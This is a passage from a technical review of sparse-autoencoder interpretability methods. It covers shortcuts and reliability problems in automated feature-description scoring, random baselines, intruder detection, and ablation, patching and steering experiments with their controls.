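A scorer could also get a high score without using the description if something else in the test reveals the answers. Chen looked for such shortcuts in fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The main sample was 1,001 runs for 500 randomly chosen features in GPT-2 small, with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. A typical run had 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't.

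In passages where the feature fires, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. In passages where it doesn't fire, the software marks a fixed number of tokens, n, which is the average number of active tokens in the firing passages, rounded up. Weakly active tokens count towards n but don't get marked, so the non-firing passages tend to have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

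Chen's rule ignores both the description and the text, and predicts that the feature fires whenever the number of marks differs from n. Every non-firing passage has exactly n marks, so the rule classifies all of those correctly. It is wrong only on the roughly 6% of firing passages that also have n marks. Its balanced accuracy is 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

The rule has an advantage because it is given n. Chen also tried a rule that doesn't use n, which predicts that the feature fires if the passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. Another rule checks only whether the centre token is marked. This works because Neuronpedia cuts most passages so that the strongest firing is in the middle, and the random number generator that places the other marks starts from the same seed each time and rarely picks the middle.

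| Method | What it uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scorers | Description and marked text | 0.838 |
| Number of marks differs from n | Marks and n | 0.969 |
| Fewer marks than the run's maximum | Marks only | 0.905 |
| Centre token has a mark | Marks only | 0.979 |
| The same, if non-firing passages had randomly placed marks | Marks only | 0.880 |

Chen found the second rule after looking at the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs from Gemma 2 2B, the rule with n scored 0.981 against 0.794, but without n the result was too uncertain to show which did better. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of passages in every run, which is good evidence that it is right.

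Newer software has a similar problem. When Chen built passages with a reimplementation of the current version of Delphi, every non-firing passage had a mark at the same position, and a rule based on that position alone scored 0.978. SAEBench, a widely used SAE benchmark, doesn't have this shortcut because it uses detection and shows the passages without marks.

The language models probably weren't counting marks. When Chen drew the marks for both kinds of passage from the same distribution, the scores of the counting and centre rules fell to about 0.5, but Llama's changed by only 0.001. Gemini may have made some use of position, since it was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a firing passage if the centre token had no mark. For Llama, the difference was small and could be chance. Still, a score of 0.838 can't show that a description is any good when a rule that ignores the description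 scores higher on the same passages.

A scorer trained on such data would have more opportunity to learn the shortcuts. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's passages, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, which is 83% as high.

To test whether descriptions help when the shortcuts are gone, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text for 49 features. Five passages per feature contained a firing at a random position, and nearly all features also had five random passages. The scorer, Jev, is a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real ones, which fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Always predicting a firing on the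 centre token gave a correlation of 0.003. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain information about when the features fire.

Jev scored higher on the original Neuronpedia passages, at 0.478, but the shortcut doesn't seem to be the reason. In a controlled comparison, shortening the passages from 64 tokens to 17 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring the strongest firing made almost no difference.

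Chen concludes that the level of these scores is weak evidence about the descriptions, but does not conclude that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features fairly similarly on the old and new passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen also rescored one published comparison, in which an SAE with 131,000 features had scored 0.03 higher than one with 16,000. Removing the shortcuts changed that gap by only 0.004. These results are limited reassurance, because when Chen planted a position cue for half of a set of features, the test for distorted rankings missed it in all 200 trials.

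### Untrained models and random directions

Even a score that depends entirely on accurate descriptions may not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They scored 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers in the largest model, but the trained versions scored clearly higher in the smallest models.

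A control experiment fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word produced a different input each time. Scores fell almost to chance, so fuzzing doesn't give high scores to just anything. The control also suggests why random models score well. A network with random weights still responds similarly each time it receives the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for that word.

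Another measurement supports this explanation. Features from random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, whereas features from trained models fired on a wider variety in later layers. "Fires on the word 'however'" can be a perfectly accurate description of what activates a feature in either kind of model, so a high score isn't evidence that training produced the feature.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained model but restricted the SAE. For each of 200 random features per SAE on Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 top-activating passages, then used it to distinguish 50 passages where the feature fired from 50 where it didn't. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

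That result is less damning than it seems. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees. That leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. Training could also freely change the encoder, which determines when a feature fires.

When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The trained SAE clearly beat this baseline, which is the more relevant one for a description of a feature's inputs. This result fits the earlier finding that SAE features score higher than random directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current metrics, not a rejection of SAEs.

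### How much the settings matter

Researchers often use description scores to compare SAE designs, but the scores also depend on the test setup. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the language model that wrote the descriptions, and their wording. It tested up to about 270 features per condition, from SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model.

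They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means a feature gets about the same score each time the researcher repeats the test, while a value near 0 means its score depends almost entirely on the settings or chance. The table gives the values for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

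| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most reliable overall. Fuzzing had matched human ratings best in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, but here even paraphrasing the description changed its scores a lot. Some of the effect of the corpus may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia, but that can't explain why scores also changed with different passages from the same corpus. An ICC can also be low because the features differ little in quality, so these figures don't necessarily mean that each score is very inaccurate.

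For every metric in both models, the design of the SAE accounted for less of the variance than these settings combined. Its largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the choice of corpus accounted for 50%. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the SAE design for less than 7%. The designs also ranked differently on different metrics. If one SAE scores slightly better than another in a different paper, the difference may therefore reflect only how each team ran the test.

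Averages over many features are more reliable than scores for single features, because much of the noise cancels out. Average detection scores on Pythia-160M varied only between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But for both simulation and detection, the ten best features in one random draw were no more likely than chance to be among the ten best in another. Someone who chooses a feature to steer or monitor because of its high score may therefore be choosing mostly by luck.

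This kind of study can't find shortcuts like Chen's, because a shortcut present in every setting raises all the scores together. The scores can then be very stable even if we learn little about the description from them.

### Scoring features without descriptions

A low score can come from a bad description, a weak scorer or a feature with no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) removes the first possibility by leaving out the description. In its main test, intruder detection, a person or language model sees four passages on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

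The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the researchers' scores, so a language model seems to be a reasonable substitute for people on this task.

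A version that takes less compute uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. The method checks whether a new passage that makes the feature fire is closer to other such passages than to ones that don't. A small model is enough, but Paulo and Belrose had to train theirs further before it worked well.

They also used the intruder test to compare strong and weak firings of the same feature. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of firings and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. When most of the passages were weak, it did no better than chance. The strongest firings apparently share a pattern that the weakest lack, and the weakest have less in common with each other.

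Intruder detection can't check a particular interpretation, since a feature can pass without anyone saying what it means. Passing also doesn't show that the model learned the feature, because people saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT too. The marks may reveal the answer here too. Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder about as many marks as the other passages but placed them at random, whereas real firings sometimes fall on neighbouring tokens. Chen identified firings in Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages with a balanced accuracy of 0.913 just by checking whether the marks formed one unbroken group.

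### Medical experts as scorers

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) asked five medical experts to predict feature activations from written descriptions. They trained SAEs on the embeddings that a search system uses to match questions with medical texts, so each feature has one activation for a whole passage rather than one per token. The experts read descriptions of 30 features and judged, on a four-point scale, whether each feature would fire on a given passage.

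The experts' average ratings predicted firing with an AUROC of 0.92. These averages correctly classified 27 of the 30 passages, with three missed firings and no false alarms. This is good evidence that people can use these descriptions, but the features were far from typical. Bouchacourt and Brison drew them at random from the 60 that scored highest in their automated test, and the SAE in their main experiments has 3,072. Averaging five experts' ratings also tends to give better predictions than one expert would. With only 30 passages, the true accuracy could be from about 74% to 97%.

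The automated results are closer to what a typical feature would give. A small medical language model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with feature activations on the collection that the descriptions came from, and 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. The experts' predictions for the selected features had a correlation of 0.81. With example passages instead of a description, the language model's correlation on the original collection fell to 0.31. Leaving out the description removes a source of error but can make the scorer's task harder.

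### Controls for a credible score

The test passages must be new. Bouchacourt and Brison excluded the passages used to write each description and all others from the same articles, because passages from one article share a subject and vocabulary. The firing passages should cover the feature's whole range, and the researcher should repeat the test with several random draws. Recomputed activations can also be wrong if the special token that marks the start of a text is missing. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's short passages without this token, their typical correlation with the stored activations was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the token was included.

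The researcher should then repeat the test with the descriptions shuffled among the features. Any remaining score above chance must come from the passages or the scorer's biases. Most descriptions in a large SAE are unrelated, so the correct descriptions can easily outscore the shuffled ones. Swapping descriptions between similar features would make the test harder, much as hard negatives do.

Shuffling the descriptions won't reveal a shortcut that the scorer isn't using, so the researcher also needs to look for rules that ignore the description, such as counting marks or checking their position. Chen would count a score as evidence for a description only if the scorer beats the best such rule with that description but not with a shuffled one. The Neuronpedia runs fail this standard even if the language models used the descriptions properly. It is better to remove the shortcuts beforehand,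 by drawing the marks for both kinds of passage from the same distribution and cutting passages so that the strongest firing can be anywhere in them.

The last control is to run the whole procedure on a random baseline chosen to fit the claim. A researcher needs an untrained model of the same size to argue that a feature reflects something the model learned, and an SAE with a random encoder to argue that the SAE's training made its features easier to describe. If the baseline scores almost as high, the descriptions may still be accurate, but their scores don't support the claim.

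## Switching features off and swapping their values

Ablation and patching can test whether a model relies on a feature, which description scores and classifier metrics can't show. The result depends on what replaces the feature's activation.

### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose the "medical advice" feature has an activation of 8 when someone asks about a rash. Zero ablation replaces the 8 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the feature's average over a dataset, perhaps 0.1. Resample ablation replaces it with the feature's activation on a randomly chosen input. Activation patching also takes the value from another input, but the researcher picks one that differs from the original in a known way, such as a question about a leaking boiler instead of a rash.

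The same procedures work on larger parts of a model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with an example. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activity of one component, such as a layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activity with the stored activity. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably carries information about the landmark's location.

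Most studies of language models measure the effect on logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The replacement value determines what the change in logits means.

| Replacement | What the unaltered run is compared with |
|---|---|
| Zero | A run in which the feature is silent |
| Mean | A run in which the feature stays at its usual level, whatever the input |
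| Resample | A run in which the feature carries information about an unrelated input |
| Patch from a matched input | A run in which the feature carries one specific alternative |

Setting a neuron to zero is often a poor way to remove the information it carries. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on a false one. A value of 5, halfway between them, would give no information about truth. Zero is far below both. On the true statement, zero ablation changes the activation three times as much as swapping in the 4 would. On the false statement, it strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it.

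Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the activations on two matched inputs, and Δ is the other input's activation minus this one's. A λ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the other input's value. In the example, zero ablation gives a λ of −5 on the true statement and 5 on the false one. Mean ablation gives a λ close to 0 on average if the dataset is balanced, but λ can be far from 0 for a pair of inputs whose activations differ only slightly. With resample ablation, λ depends on which input supplies the value.

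Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE feature, because the feature is inactive on most inputs. But it may be unusual in combination with the rest of the model's activity, which still represents a rash.

Fixing units at their average activation can do more damage than setting them to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports this result for convolutional networks that classify small photographs.

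### Keeping the SAE's error in place

An SAE never rebuilds a model's activity perfectly. With the error e included, the approximation from the start becomes exact:

x = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + e

To change feature i from its activation fᵢ to a new value v, the researcher adds (v − fᵢ)dᵢ to the original activity x. This leaves the other features and the error unchanged. If v equals fᵢ, the model runs exactly as before, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

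Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out one feature, and comparing the result with the original model wrongly counts the SAE's error as part of the feature's effect. Suppose the model's loss on some text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, is 3.00. With the full reconstruction it is 3.20, and with the feature also removed it is 3.21. The loss has risen by 0.21, but the SAE's error caused 0.20 of that. Comparing 3.21 with 3.20 avoids this problem, but it measures the feature's effect in a model that the reconstruction has already damaged, where later layers may respond to the feature differently.

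In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how far an SAE's reconstructions at one layer of a language model were from the model's natural activity. The reconstructions were farther from natural activity than samples of natural activity were from each other.

If the SAE has failed to capture part of a concept, holding the error fixed leaves that part in e, where the model can still use it after the researcher removes the feature. A small effect therefore shows that the model can do without this feature, but the model may still need the concept.

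### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, while adding it to a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results, as a case with two features shows.

| How the features combine | Remove one when both fire | Add one when neither fires |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough for medical advice | Advice continues | Advice appears |
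| Medical advice requires both | Advice stops | No advice |

A researcher who only ablates features individually would wrongly conclude in the first case that neither matters, and one who only adds them individually would make the same mistake in the second.

Patching the activation from the rash question into the boiler question tests sufficiency, and patching in the other direction tests necessity. Both results depend on the rest of the run. For example, the Eiffel Tower's activity is sufficient for "Paris" when the answer should be a location, but it would probably not produce "Paris" when the answer should be a height.

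### Selectivity and damage in image networks

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test a common assumption, that the units most selective for a class are the ones that matter most to the network. They compared each unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, μ_max, with its average on all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 6 on ships and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while one that fires only on ships has a selectivity of 1.

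They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Early layers produced most of that negative relationship, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others.

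Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could mislead people about how a network works. But they tested selectivity only for whole classes, and acknowledged that units selective for features such as textures or parts of objects might be different.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

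For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst-hit of 365 classes will lose some accuracy whatever a researcher removes, so this figure needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activity to get random directions and removed those one at a time. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than it did when they removed real units. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by over 40 points on average, while removing ten random units made almost no difference.

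Selectivity did predict this narrower kind of damage, since ablating more selective units tended to do more harm to the worst-affected class. A simple classifier, given the classes or concepts each unit responds to, picked that class for about 39% of units in networks it hadn't seen, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 365 classes. The two papers therefore agree about overall accuracy. Ablating the bed unit supports its interpretation because the damage falls on bedrooms and hostels, while the size of the total damage is little evidence either way.

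Later work has examined whether networks need selective units to learn their tasks. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a unit from a trained network can't settle this, and that the result may be misleading if several units do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a term that discouraged class selectivity. The networks didn't need class selectivity, and in some cases it made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the training data.

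All of this is consistent with the result for beds. A network might have learned to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, but the one Zhou and colleagues studied had one and recognised bedrooms less well with it switched off.

### When other components compensate

An ablation can have little effect because later components make up for the loss. Researchers measure this by comparing a component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed, with its total effect, which also includes the response of every later component.

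McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer than before. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation.

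For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that had directly contributed 1.0 would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3. The model showed this backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such behaviour.

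Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model more than made up for the loss.

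Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Before computing logits, a model divides its activity by a number S that is proportional to the activity's overall size. Removing a head often makes the activity smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the 0.5 drop, without any other component responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

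The replacement value matters here too. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, rescaling boosted the remaining logits on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup components switch on when something breaks. They had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened this signal in steps, then reversed it, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at each step. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a roughly straight line:

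contribution = own part + γλ

γ was negative for 52 of the 68 directions, so these directions oppose the main neurons' signal, and do so less as it weakens. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered support for the correct verdict by 2.1 in the unaltered model and raised it by 3.9 when the signal was strongly reversed. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the values halfway between those strengths with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range.

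On this account, the apparent repair is mostly existing opposition that weakens when its target does. The evidence is good, but it comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose directions whose associated words were about truth or falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response here, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the mix of causes seems to depend on the setting.

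Whichever account is right, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a feature does nothing. If the answer stays the same after ablation, the model can do without the feature, but the feature may still help produce that answer in ordinary runs. Measuring the feature's direct effect, or ablating suspected backups at the same time, can reveal this contribution. Because compensation is usually incomplete, a large enough sample may also show an effect.

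### States the network never enters

Interventions can also produce effects unrelated to how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues use a simple example to show how easily this happens. Suppose a model's activity on one class of inputs always lies within a circle of radius 1. Patching the first number from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so never occurs naturally, even though each of its numbers does. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching will eventually leave the natural region for nearly any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

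They also found that several common methods produce unnatural activity in real language models. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activity by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. But unnatural activity can trigger a pathway that no ordinary input activates, and the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

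### A patch that works through an inactive unit

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units. The input is a number x, the hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, and only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

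Next, we patch activity from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

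In the last row, the direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2, so its activation is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second. Patching multiplies the difference, 4/√2, by the direction and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the first run. The activation differs between the runs because of the first unit, but the output changes because patching also raises the second unit to 2, a value it never has on any input. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

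Judged by its output, this patch is as successful as patching the third unit. Ablation doesn't reveal the problem either. Setting the direction's activation to zero in the first run gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, the same output as setting the third unit to zero. Patching the first two units in full does reveal the problem, because it has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. The model receives a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then mentions John again as the person giving someone a bottle of milk, and stops just before the recipient. The model should predict "Mary", which it does using information about which name came first. They looked for a direction that carries this information using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output.

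In one MLP layer, patching along the direction the researchers found cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer's hidden activity have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the direction in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer instead increased the preference for the right name by 8%.

Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The effect was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can't read. They therefore consider this direction faithful and the MLP direction an illusion.

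### The reply and what remains in dispute

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the same test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone accepts as carrying the signal. Part of this unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), also has no effect on the output, because raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves y unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains, and the accepted direction would count as an illusion under the test.

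This calculation depends on whether the remaining part is first rescaled to length 1, as it is in Makelov and colleagues' code. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse, but here it gives hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. The direction that works through the inactive unit also gives 5 after rescaling, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. Without rescaling, this direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the accepted direction does. Neither version of the test can identify the bad direction in this network, so the reply's main point still holds.

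Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in preference can also mean very little. If the model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the model still chooses the same name. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and didn't test it on others.

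The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a model's mechanism. The small network's output can also be written as x − x + x, where the first two terms come from two directions in the first two units and cancel exactly. In this form, the patch changes one of two real signals. Wu and colleagues see this as a fact about the network's geometry and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible and that the choice between descriptions is arbitrary in the small network. But they think it unlikely that so many layers of a real model would contain signals that cancel almost perfectly. They found such a direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that the search doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

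Both sides can accept that patching along a direction shows the direction can control the output. But a successful patch alone doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the second claim testable by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they could switch them off after a successful patch and see whether the patch still worked. They trained DAS on models with these pathways in a task about choosing "he" or "she". The pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful patches, except with a type of pathway designed to be hard to detect.

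Two common measures of how far patched activity is from natural activity didn't help. Their AUROCs were 0.21 to 0.46 on this task, so the wrong-mechanism patches tended to look more natural than the others. A better method limits later neurons to their range in ordinary runs and checks whether the answer stays the same. Its AUROC was 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When only the combination of values was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

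In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary use but common when the search is kept away from those directions. However, this check could miss cases where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination of values is abnormal. An SAE doesn't search for directions that change the output, so its features are probably less prone to this problem. That advantage shrinks if a researcher tries thousands of features and keeps the one with the largest effect.

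### Controls for ablation and patching

The first comparison should be with random features that fire on the same inputs at about the same strength. The size of an edit is the change in activation times the length of the decoder direction. If the "medical advice" feature goes from 8 to 0 and its direction has length 1, the edit has size 8. Removing a random feature with an activation of 0.5 is a much smaller edit, so the medical feature would probably look more important even if its meaning were irrelevant. If no other feature fires strongly enough, the researcher can add a random direction scaled to the same size. Zhou and colleagues' rotated directions served a similar purpose, although they didn't match the size of each edit.

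The researcher should also measure outputs that shouldn't change if the interpretation is right. If removing the feature stops medical advice but also stops advice about boilers and makes ordinary text less fluent, either the feature does something broader or the edit has damaged the model. Averages over all outputs aren't enough, since they hid the damage to bedrooms and youth hostels.

Trying several replacement values shows whether the result depends on one of them. An effect that appears only with zero ablation may occur because zero is an unusual value for the feature, not because information was lost. Resample ablation needs more than one replacement. McGrath and colleagues used fifteen for each prompt because the results varied substantially between replacements.

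A researcher who finds a direction by search should also patch the whole component that contains it. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the component has none, as with GPT-2's MLP layer, the direction patch may be using a pathway that is normally inactive. It may instead have separated two real signals that usually cancel. To tell which, the researcher would need to trace what later layers read.

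## Amplifying features in steering experiments

Steering tests what a model writes when the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to its activity:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation at a token, d is the feature's direction and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from what the direction promotes. Researchers usually make the same edit at every token of the prompt and the answer.

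A variant called clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value. If the unedited activation is 3 on one token and 0 on the next, clamping to 50 adds 47d at the first token and 50d at the second.

The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic amplified this feature, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*). Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explains that such experiments were meant to verify interpretations.

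### Choosing a strength and judging the text

If the steering strength is too low, the output doesn't change, and if it is too high, the model repeats one word or writes nonsense. The useful range differs between features, so researchers try several strengths on one set of prompts and test the best one on another.

Steering strengths from different studies are hard to compare because the units differ. Anthropic held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its highest natural activation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses multiples of the strongest feature activation on the prompt. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tests twenty fixed values from 100 to 575.

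Someone then has to judge the text. In AxBench, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, the steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a second language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for fluency (f) and for following the instruction (i). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/f + 1/i)

If the concept, instruction or fluency score is zero, the overall score is also zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give two examples. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, a model asked to translate "good evening" into French answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. This answer scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a "China" feature amplified, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing. That answer scored 2 for concept but 0 for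 instruction, so its overall score was 0.

The judge also makes mistakes. With a "Spain" feature amplified, a model wrote its code comments in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of the texts more generously than the language-model judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another.

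### Good detectors that steer badly

AxBench tests detection and steering separately. In the detection test, features chosen with labelled examples did far better than those chosen by their existing descriptions. The table gives the steering scores, out of 2, at two layers of the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
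| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the model's activity | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
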